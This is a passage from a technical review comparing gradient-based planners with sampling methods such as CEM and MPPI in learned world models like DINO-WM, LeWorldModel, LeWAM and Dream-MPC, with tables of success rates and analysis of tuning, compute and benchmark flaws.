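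Virtual states may be safer for small corrections. Feng and colleagues start from a CEM plan and adjust its actions together with a trajectory of free virtual states, penalizing gaps in the trajectory and departures from the original actions. They then compare the resulting plans by the model's actual forecasts and keep the CEM plan if none is better. With replanning every five moves, this raised success at the end from 55.0% to 57.7% on TwoRoom and from 49.0% to 50.0% on Push-T. Adjusting only the actions with Adam gave 56.0% and 50.3%, so including virtual states was 1.7 points better on TwoRoom and 0.3 points worse on Push-T.

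## How does it compare with sampling in JEPA-style models?

Most groups that build JEPA-style world models plan with CEM or another sampler. Gradient descent did badly in early tests, which encouraged that choice. In later comparisons, gradient descent beats sampling on some tasks, but its success rate on the same task with the same kind of model can differ by more than 40 percentage points between research teams.

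### The first comparison

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared CEM and gradient descent using the same DINO-WM model and the same squared distance to the goal. Each planner optimized one action sequence per problem, which the agent executed without replanning. CEM reached 80% of the goals in PointMaze and 86% on Push-T, while gradient descent reached 22% and 28%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that regularization, in training or in the planning cost, would improve the results, and left this to future work. The adversarial training of Agrawal and colleagues is one form of such regularization.

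CEM's main drawback was speed. With 100 candidates and ten rounds, a single plan took 53 seconds on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor.

### Four planners on eight tasks

Terver and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam and Nevergrad. Nevergrad is an open-source library of gradient-free optimizers that selects an algorithm automatically. In this comparison, it always selected a relative of CEM that converges more slowly and explores more.

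Three of the eight tasks (PointMaze, Wall and Push-T) come from DINO-WM. Two come from Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and require the arm to reach a point, in one case around a wall. Two more take place in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen, where the arm reaches for an object or puts down one it has already picked up. The world models for these two tasks learned from DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, without any data from the kitchen. For the eighth task, Terver and colleagues filmed 16 videos of a real arm and compared the planned hand movements with the recorded ones.

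The samplers scored 300 candidates per round, for 30 rounds on the first three tasks and 15 on the others. The gradient planners take 500 steps by default. Plans covered 30 moves, except in the kitchen (15) and on the real-arm videos (3). These are the results with DINO-WM and the squared distance:

| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6% | 54.2% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
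| Wall | 64.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Push-T | 66.0% | 47.6% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Metaworld, reach around a wall | 35.1% | 27.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1% | 25.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Robocasa, place | 21.7% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 21.5% |
| Real-arm videos (score) | 39.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Standard deviations are about 8 to 10 points on Metaworld and up to 17 in Robocasa, so only the large differences there mean much.

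Gradient descent did best on Metaworld. Terver and colleagues attribute this to a fairly smooth cost surface and to goals that the arm can reach by getting closer at every step. On PointMaze, Wall and Push-T, the agent often has to move away from the goal first, and gradient descent gets stuck in local minima. They describe two typical failures on Wall. In one, the agent runs into the wall and can't get to the door, which also happens with the samplers. In the other, the agent starts near the border of the image and moves to the border, where the planning cost has a local minimum. They attribute the poor results on the real-arm videos to a cost surface with many separate valleys.

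Their explanation fits the table, but other differences between the tasks, such as replanning, could produce the same pattern. On PointMaze, Wall and Push-T the agent executes a single plan to the end, while on Metaworld it executes half of each plan and replans six or seven times per episode. When Agrawal and colleagues tested the unmodified DINO-WM on Wall, replanning brought gradient descent from far behind CEM to within two points of it. Much of the gradient planners' apparent inability to deal with walls may therefore come from planning only once. But replanning isn't always enough, since in Robocasa the agent replans 12 times and the gradient planners still almost never reach the object.

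Terver and colleagues write that gradient-based planning does reasonably well in Robocasa, but their results support this only for placing an object, and only with DINO-WM. With the improved model they propose, gradient descent succeeded in 10.5% of the placing trials and CEM in 30.7%.

The gradient planners' score of zero on the real-arm videos is also hard to interpret. The score is 800 times the amount by which the average error falls below 0.1, and it is zero for any larger error. CEM's sampled movements were limited to a length of 0.1, which caps how far they can stray from the recorded ones. If the gradient planners had no equally tight limit, their zero may reflect the size of their actions more than the quality of their search. The same could apply in Robocasa, because both tasks use models trained on DROID actions in their original units, whereas the other tasks rescale actions to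 a standard deviation of one.

Adam and plain gradient descent also score within half a point of each other in every row, which is odd because Adam rescales each coordinate's gradient and plain descent doesn't. The default learning rate of 1 is five to ten times what Agrawal and colleagues and *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* use, so Adam's steps may have been too large.

The choice of planner affects which model looks best. Terver and colleagues chose CEM first, then varied the encoder, predictor and training to improve the model. Replacing DINO-WM with this improved model raised CEM's success rate on the Metaworld reaching task from 44.8% to 58.2% but lowered gradient descent's from 62.2% to 55.3%. The standard deviations are large, but a model selected for its results with CEM need not be the best one for gradient descent.

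### What recent systems use

V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans on physical robot arms, searches over only four numbers per action, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. With so few dimensions and frequent replanning, CEM needs little compute. The planner limits each hand movement to a length of 0.1, less than the typical variation in the recordings. Terver and colleagues found that this limit improved planning. They also found and fixed an error in the predictor's training code. After retraining, the planned actions were much closer to the recorded ones, although images decoded from the two versions' predictions looked very similar. Realistic predictions along a recorded trajectory are evidently poor evidence that a planner can use the model.

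LeWorldModel's small latent state makes its 9,000 CEM rollouts practical. The model represents an image with roughly 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM, and Maes and colleagues report planning up to 48 times faster. On an H100 GPU, those rollouts take 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, depending on the task. The speed advantage of gradients therefore matters less than it did when 1,000 rollouts took most of a minute on older hardware.

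Two newer systems keep the sampler but change what it samples. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that CEM draws its first candidates from a Gaussian, while recorded actions are coordinated and depend on the state. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, a Gaussian candidate is a series of unrelated twitches, unlike the actions the model was trained on.

Their remedy is a learned code, called a skill, for every four consecutive actions. One network compresses recorded actions into skills, and another turns a skill back into actions that suit the current state. Training pushes the skills toward a standard Gaussian, which is also the distribution CEM starts from. The world model predicts the effect of a skill directly. Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a bound on its prediction error $e$ for the planner's first candidates:

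$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim q}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a skill, $\pi_0$ is the planner's starting distribution, $q$ is the distribution of skills in the training data at that state, and $B$ is the largest possible error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $\pi_0$ and $q$ differ. If they are the same, the model is as accurate on the first candidates as it was in training.

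With three JEPA world models and four standard tasks, searching over raw actions reached 87% of goals 20 moves away but only 42% of goals 80 moves away. Searching over skills raised success on the 80-move goals to 62%. For the four-legged robot, it raised success on goals two maze cells away from 0.4% to 38%. The gains disappeared when Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the training term that matches skills to the Gaussian. They tested four samplers and no gradient planner, but the bound applies to the starting point of any planner that draws it from the same Gaussian. The bound holds for only one prediction step and does not cover where the search goes afterwards.

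Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, have a similar aim. Their system includes a policy that turns Gaussian noise into actions, and the planner searches over the noise instead of the actions. Before decoding a candidate, they rescale its noise to the length that training samples typically have, so the policy receives familiar input. They search over noise because sampling raw actions with LeWorldModel failed on their small sets of human demonstrations (206 for Push-T). They suspect the planner was optimizing for outcomes that the model had wrongly predicted.

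### LeWAM

Hegde and colleagues call their system LeWAM, but a different team, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), uses the same name for a system that uses gradients. This second *LeWAM* trains an encoder, a world model and a policy together, in a network of about 17 million parameters. The policy receives the goal image and draws several plausible action sequences in parts, using the world model to predict the state from which each next part continues. Five Adam steps then refine each sequence, with a small penalty to keep it near the policy's proposal. The planner picks the version with the lowest predicted cost, and the agent executes five moves and replans.

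LeWAM averaged 93.5% success on ten simulated tasks, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel with CEM. Its lead grew with distance to the goal. On Push-T, LeWAM reached 94.7% of goals 25 moves away, against 68.7% for LeWorldModel, and 43.3% of goals 100 moves away, against 2.7%. Planning on Push-T took 21 milliseconds with LeWAM and 414 with CEM.

These figures don't isolate the planner, because the two systems have different world models and only one has a policy. The policy alone averaged 86.7% on four of the tasks, and adding planning raised this to 91.5%. Most of the gain came on Push-T, which rose from 85.3% to 98.7%. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several proposals rather than from the gradient steps.

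Fu and colleagues also ran CEM on LeWAM's dynamics without the policy. It reached 84.0% on Push-T, about the same as the policy alone, and 86.0% on Cube, 14 points below the policy alone. With LeWorldModel's dynamics, CEM reached 92.4% on Push-T and 63.8% on Cube. LeWAM's dynamics were therefore no better than LeWorldModel's for CEM on Push-T, so LeWAM's lead on that task must come from the policy and the refinement.

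Fu and colleagues ran only the policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC plans on physical arms but uses CEM, so neither experiment tests a gradient planner on a real robot.

### The comparisons side by side

The table's percentages are success rates, in the same order as the tasks in the middle column. Fu and Ning's row is for LeWorldModel without added straightening.

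| Comparison | Model and tasks | Gradient planner | CEM | Where success is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DINO-WM; PointMaze, Push-T; one plan | 22%, 28% | 80%, 86% | Simulator |
| Terver and colleagues | DINO-WM; PointMaze, Wall, Push-T; one plan | 14.5%, 0.1%, 8.1% | 81.6%, 64.1%, 66.0% | Simulator |
| Terver and colleagues | DINO-WM; Metaworld reach, reach around a wall; replanning | 62.2%, 50.0% | 44.8%, 35.1% | Simulator |
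| Terver and colleagues | DINO-WM; Robocasa reach, place; replanning | 2.9%, 21.9% | 19.1%, 21.7% | Simulator |
| Terver and colleagues | DINO-WM; real-arm videos | Score of 0 | Score of 39.4 | Agreement with recorded actions |
| Agrawal and colleagues (adversarial training) | DINO-WM, retrained for gradients only; PointMaze, Wall, Push-T; replanning | 98%, 96%, 92% | 92%, 82%, 92% | Simulator |
| Fu and Ning | LeWorldModel; Push-T, Cube, TwoRoom, Reacher | 85%, 59%, 41%, 77% | 89%, 63%, 77%, 83% | Simulator |
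| Psenka and colleagues (GRASP) | DINO-WM; Push-T, 50 moves | 43.4% | 30.2% | World model |
| Fu and colleagues | LeWAM against LeWorldModel; Push-T, goals 25 and 100 moves away; replanning | 94.7%, 43.3% | 68.7%, 2.7% | Simulator |

Fu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes the original success test for Cube in 42.7% of episodes, because the test checks only the cube's position, which often barely changes in 25 moves. Adding a check on the arm's position lowered this figure to 2.7%. If Fu and Ning used the original test, their Cube results of 59% and 63% are only about 16 and 20 percentage points better than doing nothing.

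The starting position also matters. CEM with LeWorldModel scored 92.4% on Push-T in one of Fu and colleagues' tests and 68.7% in another with goals equally far ahead. In the harder test, every episode began at the first frame of a recording, perhaps before the pusher had reached the block.

### What drives the differences

Tuning accounts for a large part of the difference. Three teams tested gradient descent and CEM on Push-T with DINO-WM, using a single plan per problem. Gradient descent succeeded in 28% of trials and CEM in 86% for Zhou and colleagues, compared with 54% and 78% for Agrawal and colleagues, and 8% and 66% for Terver and colleagues. The gradient planner in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* reached 56% with DINO-WM's features. The goals differ between these tests, which may also affect the results.

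Tuning effort was also unequal within at least one of the studies. Terver and colleagues list one set of default values for the gradient planners, but they chose the samplers' settings in a careful grid search on DINO-WM and found that success was very sensitive to them. For example, the sampler Nevergrad, without tuning, scored 39 points below CEM on Wall with the same number of rollouts, and a small change to its algorithm could lower its score by another 20.

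CEM also usually gets more compute. If a gradient step counts as three units and a rollout as one, 500 gradient steps on a single plan take 1,500 units, while CEM used 9,000 on the same tasks. Fu and Ning's gradient planner used 300 units and their CEM 3,840. A planner stuck in a local minimum gains nothing from more steps, but it could use the extra compute to try new starting points. If each start on Push-T had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of six starts would succeed in about 39% of problems. This estimate is optimistic because some problems are hard from every start, yet it is still well below CEM's 66%. On Wall, six starts with a 0.1% chance each would hardly help. Unequal compute can therefore explain part of the gap on Push-T but almost none on Wall.

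The horizon affects both planners. Terver and colleagues derive how prediction errors grow if the model can stretch the difference between two states by a factor of at most $\Lambda$ per step and makes an error of at most $\delta$ on a true state:

$$\text{error after } H \text{ steps} \;\le\; \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1} \qquad (\Lambda \neq 1).$$

With $\Lambda = 1.2$, the bound is about 10$\delta$ after six steps and 187$\delta$ after 20. The same stretching factor limits how fast the product of state Jacobians can grow, so less stretching helps both gradients and the accuracy of every planner's forecasts. Terver and colleagues slowed error growth by also training the model on its own predictions. Two-step rollouts in training worked best for the simulated tasks, and six-step rollouts worked best for the real-arm videos. They think longer rollouts reduce the stretching but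 make the model less accurate on true states, so they are worthwhile only if the data are noisy.

CEM doesn't generally have an advantage at longer horizons. Its success with raw actions fell by half between 20 and 80 moves in the Skill-JEPA experiments. In Psenka and colleagues' tests inside the model, plain gradient descent overtook it at 50 moves.

The number of action dimensions probably matters as well, but the evidence doesn't separate it from other causes. On Transport, where two robot arms pass an object between them, each move has 14 numbers, so a 25-move plan has 350. CEM with LeWorldModel succeeded in 2.8% of trials there, while doing nothing succeeded in 3.3%. LeWAM reached 83.3%. The training data were about 1,000 purposeful demonstrations, so a random candidate is also very unlike the training data. Fu and colleagues didn't try gradient descent from a random start on this task,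 so we don't know whether gradients alone would work better with so many dimensions.

Contact does not fully explain the gap between CEM and gradient descent. In Terver and colleagues' results, the gap is 58 points on Push-T and 67 on PointMaze, which has no block to push. With LeWorldModel, Fu and Ning found a gap of only four points on Push-T. Both Push-T results involve pushing the same block, so the latent space, the planner's settings or the choice of problems must account for much of the difference between them. LeWorldModel's compact latent space may help, as compressing DINO-WM's features did in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*.

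The cost function affects both planners, but in different ways. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences lowered CEM's success on Wall from 64.1% to 48.7%, and gradient descent's success on the Metaworld reaching task from 62.2% to 50.9%. CEM uses only the order of the candidates' costs, so multiplying every cost by ten does not affect it, whereas plain gradient descent would take steps ten times as large.

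This difference matters when researchers change the encoder. Terver and colleagues found that relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large encoder than with a small one. Near the goal, small movements of the arm barely changed the image embedding, and the arm hovered around its target without reaching it. Adding measured joint or hand positions to the latent state and the cost helped. A flat cost near the goal weakens the gradient and also makes CEM's ranking depend on small prediction errors.

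### Does CEM find better plans or safer ones?

CEM's lead could come from finding plans with lower predicted cost, or from a narrower search that stays where the model is accurate. None of these comparisons reports the predicted costs of both planners' plans, which would distinguish the two explanations, so the evidence is indirect and differs between tasks.

On Wall, the evidence points to poor search. Terver and colleagues show failed attempts in which the cost levels off while the agent is stuck at the wall or the image border. Psenka and colleagues ran tests inside the model, where exploiting its errors isn't a disadvantage. Gradient descent also did worse than CEM there, but only by about six points on their wall task and seven on 30-move Push-T plans. Terver and colleagues used the same horizon and the same kind of model but found a gap of 58 points in the simulator, which is far too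 large for an inherent weakness of gradient search to explain. Poor settings, exploited model errors, or both must have caused most of it.

Sampling seems safe on PointMaze, where Agrawal and colleagues measured a large gap between model and simulator for gradient plans and almost none for CEM plans. The training data may explain this, since Zhou and colleagues trained their PointMaze model on fully random trajectories, which resemble the random sequences that CEM tries first. The four-legged robot's recordings instead contain coordinated steps, which CEM's twitches don't resemble. But random data don't guarantee safety. LeWorldModel's Reacher recordings also come from a random policy, yet CEM had one of its highest adversarial rates there in Tian and colleagues' tests.

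CEM's search isn't always narrow either. Suppose the planning cost doesn't depend on one coordinate of the plan. The $K$ candidates that CEM keeps are then a random selection in that coordinate, and each round moves the mean by a random amount. After $R$ rounds, starting from a spread of 1, the mean has a variance of

$$\frac{R}{K}.$$

With LeWorldModel's 30 rounds and 30 kept candidates, the variance is 1, the same as for a single random draw. With Terver and colleagues' 30 rounds and ten kept candidates, it is 3. A few searches whose spread happens to grow contribute much of this average, so most plans drift less. After ten rounds with 30 kept candidates, CEM's variance is only 1/3, so stopping early keeps it closer to typical actions. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' observation that CEM's success on Wall peaked after 11 rounds. A gradient planner that starts from zero leaves such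 a coordinate at exactly zero, so its plans vary less than CEM's along that coordinate.

Terver and colleagues also saw samplers exploit their models. In a Metaworld task where the arm has to move an object between bins, they decoded the model's forecast for a plan Nevergrad found, and it showed the arm lifting the object. In the simulator, the arm moved to the target without the object. On Wall, two versions of their model predicted recorded trajectories equally well, but the planner occasionally chose very large actions when using one of them.

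So CEM is safer mostly because of where it starts and when it stops, and a gradient planner can do the same. It can start from zero or from a policy's proposal, take few steps, and penalize moving far from the starting point. Fu and colleagues start from a policy's proposal and use both few steps and the penalty. On LeWAM's dynamics, their planner reached 97% to 99% success on Push-T, compared with 84% for CEM starting from a broad Gaussian, and stopped improving after five gradient steps.

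## What do a learned policy or sampling add to gradients?

A gradient step can only improve the plan it starts from. Sampling can supply many different starting plans, and a learned policy a few good ones. Most planners that combine these methods use latent models that, like TD-MPC2's, also predict reward and long-run value. Their plans can be as short as three actions, so multiplying many Jacobians together is rarely the main problem.

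### Gradient steps on sampled plans

The simplest combination runs gradient descent from many plans at once and keeps the best result. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, used it as a baseline on LeWorldModel, minimizing latent distance. For TwoRoom goals 25 moves away, they refined 100 plans with 30 Adam steps each and reached 94.7% success, against 84.0% for CEM. With 300 plans and ten steps each, Adam reached 94.0% on Reacher, against 98.7% for CEM, and both reached 74.0% on Cube. If a gradient evaluation counts as three rollouts, both planners used the equivalent of 9,000 rollouts.

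In Fu and Ning's tests on TwoRoom, gradient descent had reached only 41% and CEM 77%. The two test setups differ, but the number of starting plans probably explains part of the change, because only some plans get stuck at the wall.

GradCEM, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, adds gradient steps to CEM. In each round it takes one gradient step on every candidate, refits the sampling distribution to the best ones, and replaces the rest with new samples. On the simulated mass with several hard obstacles, pure gradient descent got stuck, while GradCEM found better plans. With learned PlaNet models and three seeds per task, GradCEM did better than CEM by a statistically significant margin on two of six tasks, a pendulum and a running cheetah. On the other four, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. GradCEM also used more compute, because it took gradient steps while using the same number of candidates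 and rounds as CEM.

*CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) refines only the best sampled plan. The planner draws 15,000 plans at the start of an episode to avoid a poor local optimum. After that, it draws 50 per decision, centered on the previous plan, and improves the best one with ten gradient steps. If a step would lower the predicted reward, the planner tries a shorter one. CEM-GD did better than CEM, which used 5,000 samples per decision, on a cheetah task and a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. The two methods did about equally well on two easier tasks.

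CEM-GD used a hundredth of CEM's samples but took only about a quarter less time (roughly 2.6 seconds per decision against 3.4). CEM's time depended mainly on its number of rounds. Five rounds took about 0.4 seconds whether it drew 50 samples in total or 500. It drew its 5,000 samples in 50 rounds of 100. Five rounds of 1,000 might have been faster than CEM-GD, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

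A refined plan can also turn out worse than the original. Feng and colleagues keep the CEM plan as a fallback and use the model's score to choose between the two. This catches failed gradient steps, but not plans whose cost the model underestimates.

### Grad-MPC and its policy start

S V, Jalagam and colleagues (2023) dropped CEM's refitting altogether in *Gradient-based Planning with World Models*. Their planner, Grad-MPC, draws random plans, improves each one by gradient steps and executes the first action of the best. It replaced CEM in PlaNet, both for collecting training data and for testing. After 100,000 environment steps, Grad-MPC had a higher average return than the original PlaNet on four of five tasks. Its lead was by far the largest on Reacher (663 against 82), while PlaNet did better on the cart and pole (563 against 470). S V and colleagues acknowledge that local optima limit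 the planner and that a policy network beats it given enough training data.

Their second planner, Policy+Grad-MPC, starts from the actions that Dreamer's policy proposes. They tested it on two tasks with sparse rewards. The average return rose from 609 to 726 for catching a ball in a cup and from 640 to 701 for the cart and pole. The standard deviations on the ball task were 337 and 237, so that gain could be due to chance.

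Spieler and Behnke couldn't reproduce these results. In their implementation, Policy+Grad-MPC did worse than Dreamer's policy on three of four tasks, scoring 591 against 751 on the cheetah task, for instance. They attribute this to Policy+Grad-MPC's single-step planning horizon, which makes the search shortsighted.

### How Dream-MPC works

Dream-MPC, the planner that Spieler and Behnke propose, looks three steps ahead in TD-MPC2's latent space. At each decision it does the following:

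```
roll out the policy in the model to get 5 candidate plans
mix each action: 90% new proposal, 10% the action planned earlier for this moment
for each candidate:
    roll out the model and compute the score S
    a ← a + 0.1 · ∂S/∂a
execute the first action of the candidate with the highest S
```

**Policy candidates.** The policy is stochastic, so its five rollouts differ. With a deterministic policy, the planner adds small perturbations to the actions. Five plans give some protection against local optima, but all five are close to what the policy would do anyway.

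In the published pseudocode, the planner takes one gradient step but ranks the candidates by the scores it computed before that step, so it never checks whether the step improved the plan. Cai and colleagues instead score each refined plan again and keep the original among the candidates.

**Reuse of earlier actions.** The agent executes only the first action of each plan, but the mixing step keeps part of the work spent on the later actions. An improvement to a later action carries over to the next decision at a tenth of its size and to the one after that at a hundredth.

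**Uncertainty penalty.** TD-MPC2 has five networks that each estimate the value $Q$. Their disagreement is a sign that the model has seen little data near a state and action. The uncertainty $u$ is the mean of the five estimates times their standard deviation, and the score is

$$S = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big[\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) - \lambda u_h\big] + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H) - \lambda u_H,$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$. If the estimates average 100 and have a standard deviation of 2, then $u$ is 200 and the penalty is 2.

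The factor for the mean is meant to adapt the penalty to tasks with different reward scales, but it overcorrects. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the predicted return by ten and the penalty by a hundred. This may explain why TD-MPC2's return fell from 5,037 to 399 when Spieler and Behnke added the same penalty to MPPI on a task where a humanoid has to reach a point with its hand and returns are in the thousands. Dream-MPC's return hardly changed on the same task (4,348 with the penalty and 4,239 without it), perhaps because its five candidates are similar, so the penalty can't change the selection much.

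Dream-MPC evaluates its model $5 \times 1 \times 3 = 15$ times per decision (candidates × rounds × steps), while MPPI in TD-MPC2 uses $512 \times 6 \times 3 = 9{,}216$ evaluations. The figure of 15 leaves out the backward passes and the rollouts that produce the candidates. If a gradient counts as three rollouts, Dream-MPC uses the equivalent of about 20 rollouts per decision and MPPI uses 3,072, still about 150 times as many.

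Dream-MPC's smaller number of evaluations saves almost no time on a desktop GPU, because the GPU evaluates MPPI's candidates in parallel. On Acrobot, a decision took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with MPPI. With Dreamer's recurrent model, Dream-MPC took 45 milliseconds for 75 evaluations, while PlaNet's CEM took 31 milliseconds for 120,000. A missing batched operation in the software slowed the gradients down in that test. Needing fewer evaluations could matter more on a robot's onboard computer, which can't run hundreds of rollouts at once, but Spieler and Behnke didn't measure that.

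### Results with a weak and a strong policy

Spieler and Behnke trained or downloaded finished models and changed only the planner. The tests cover eight tasks each from the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies that swing, swim or run), HumanoidBench (a humanoid robot with two hands) and Metaworld. They used two kinds of model. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with a high predicted value. BMPC, a later extension by another team, trains the policy to imitate the MPPI planner, which gives a much stronger policy. These are the averages, with success rates for Metaworld and returns for the others:

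| Benchmark | Model | Policy alone | Dream-MPC | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | TD-MPC2 | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| | BMPC | 706 | 725 | 711 |
| HumanoidBench | TD-MPC2 | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| | BMPC | 428 | 874 | 769 |
| Metaworld | TD-MPC2 | 38% | 62% | 67% |
| | BMPC | 83% | 79% | 58% |

With BMPC, Dream-MPC beat MPPI on all three benchmarks, and its mean normalized score over the 24 tasks was 20.5% higher. The clearest gains were on HumanoidBench, where it had the higher return on seven of eight tasks. On the running task, the return was 302 with Dream-MPC, 139 with MPPI and 91 with the policy alone. On the eighth task, a maze, MPPI scored 349 and Dream-MPC 266.

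With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC improved on the policy but lost to MPPI. On DeepMind Control, four tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid account for 88% of the gap between Dream-MPC's score of 433 and MPPI's 657. On Dog Walk, the policy scored 298, Dream-MPC 389 and MPPI 933. The usual argument that gradients have their greatest advantage when there are many action dimensions, such as the dog's 38, assumes that descent can continue until it reaches a good plan. Dream-MPC takes only one step from each of five poor plans, which improves them little, whereas MPPI can shift its whole sampling distribution six or more times. Spieler and Behnke report that more gradient steps help in this setting but require more computation.

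A weak policy can also come with poor value estimates. Spieler and Behnke trained a TD-MPC2 model for Dog Run without a planner and had it estimate the value of episodes produced by BMPC's better policy. It predicted almost the same value for every episode, and that value was far too low, presumably because the model had never seen actions that lead to a high reward. A value function that can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones gives a planner little signal for improving its actions. When MPPI had collected the training data, the estimates were still too low but much closer to the actual values.

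Sampling also helps during training, because its random candidates bring the agent into situations that the policy would not reach. Spieler and Behnke tested this by letting Dream-MPC collect the training data itself. It matched or beat MPPI on simpler control tasks but ended slightly lower on high-dimensional ones, which they attribute to less exploration. The uncertainty penalty and the reuse of actions also mattered more here than with already trained models.

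On Metaworld, BMPC's policy had a success rate of 83% on its own, 79% with Dream-MPC and 58% with MPPI. Each of the three training runs per task either always succeeded or always failed, so the difference between the policy and Dream-MPC is one run out of 24, which is too small to interpret. MPPI had six fewer successful runs than the policy. This suggests ranking error, because MPPI's candidates include samples from the policy and it evidently chose worse ones.

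### Separating the gradient from the policy

*Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025) treats two ways of using a policy's proposals as separate methods. One samples $K$ proposals from a diffusion policy and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which takes $K$ model evaluations that can run in parallel. The other improves a proposal with $M$ gradient steps, which takes $M$ evaluations in sequence. Doing both takes $K \times M$ evaluations.

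Dream-MPC does both, so its gains over the policy could come from choosing among five candidates rather than from the gradient. An ablation with BMPC models separates the two:

| Version | Acrobot | Humanoid Run | Humanoid Reach | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 564 | 458 | 2,117 | 100% |
| Dream-MPC without gradient ascent | 579 | 496 | 2,362 | 97% |
| Full Dream-MPC | 596 | 531 | 4,348 | 67% |
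| Without uncertainty penalty | 583 | 524 | 4,239 | 100% |
| Without policy prior | 554 | 7 | 842 | 70% |

On Humanoid Run, choosing among the candidates (together with the penalty and reuse) added 38 points to the policy's return, and the gradient step added another 35. The standard deviations over three seeds are 15 to 38 points, so neither gain is measured precisely. The gradient step's contribution is much clearer on Humanoid Reach, where it accounts for 1,986 of the 2,231 points gained. On Acrobot, all versions are within about one standard deviation of each other.

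The version without a policy prior starts from 512 Gaussian plans and takes five gradient steps on each. It searches far more than the full method, yet its return on Humanoid Run was 7. A three-step plan for the humanoid has 63 numbers, and most random choices of these numbers make it fall. The value estimate is also least reliable in such unfamiliar states. On Acrobot, which has a single motor, starting from random plans lowered the return by only 42 points.

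On Button Press, the full method succeeded in 67% of episodes and the policy alone in 100%. Success was also 100% when Spieler and Behnke kept the gradient and removed the uncertainty penalty, and 97% when they kept the penalty and removed the gradient, so the combination of the two apparently caused the drop. The drop comes from one of three training runs and may not recur, but it shows that planning on top of a policy that already works can make results worse.

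Tests with Dreamer's models suggest that starting a planner from the policy isn't enough by itself. A CEM planner that also used the policy scored 43 on a hopping task and 674 on the cheetah, while Dream-MPC scored 298 and 836. Dreamer's policy scored 182 and 751 without planning. The planners were active during training, so the score differences reflect both better plans and better training data.

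### Learning how to use the gradient

Plain gradient descent applies the same update rule to every problem. Sommer and Schilling train a small network that uses the gradient to compute the update. Their planner, RP1, starts with all actions at zero. In each of eight rounds, it rolls out the plan and gives the network the plan, the gradient and the predicted cost, which is a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The network returns a change to the whole plan. They train it on many pairs of start and goal by backpropagating the predicted cost through the frozen world model into the network's weights.

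The table shows success rates with LeWorldModel. Sommer and Schilling ran CEM and Adam with latent distance and with the learned cost, and the figures are for whichever worked better:

| Task | CEM, 9,000 rollouts | Adam, 3,000 rollouts | RP1, 9 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goals 100 moves away | 73.0% | 68.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 71.7% | 95.3% |
| Cube, goals 25 moves away | 80.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
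| Cube, goals 100 moves away | 77.7% | 70.7% | 85.3% |

RP1 planned 13 times faster than CEM for a single robot and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one GPU. An agent that did nothing passed the Cube test in 56.0% of episodes with near goals and 45.3% with distant ones, so the differences between planners on Cube are larger relative to the improvement a planner can make over doing nothing.

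It is less clear that the network learned to search. It never sees the current state or the goal directly, which Sommer and Schilling say forces it to learn a general rule for improving plans. But every search starts from the same plan, so the first gradient depends only on the state and goal. On Cube that gradient has 125 numbers, and the network may be able to identify the state and goal from them and recall a suitable plan, as a policy would. A comparison with a policy trained on the same cost would settle this, but Sommer and Schilling didn't include one.

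RP1 also had more tuning than CEM and Adam. Sommer and Schilling chose RP1's training checkpoint for each setting by running 43,200 simulated episodes, but took the budgets for CEM and Adam from earlier work. RP1 needs separate training for each world model and goal distance.

Training through a frozen model also teaches the planner to exploit the model's errors. In some failed Cube episodes, LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to a gripper that had missed it. Sommer and Schilling then fine-tuned the world model on the results of running RP1's plans in the simulator, and retrained the planner. On the near goals, the success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another JEPA-style model.

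### Gradients against more samples on 52 models

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Cai and colleagues ran a narrower test on 52 trained TD-MPC2 models for 32 DeepMind Control tasks. They compared CEM plus gradient refinement against CEM plus extra samples, each using 993 planning units per decision. Both planners started from the policy's proposal and looked three steps ahead. The agents played 32 test episodes of 500 decisions, with returns of up to 1,000.

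Cai and colleagues first measured how much the gradient steps reduce the plan's cost as predicted by the model. This "model gain" is the predicted cost of plain CEM's plan minus the predicted cost of the refined search's plan, averaged over 320 saved states. It was positive for 51 of the 52 models. It exceeded 0.1 for ten models, which they designated as a separate group before the main comparison.

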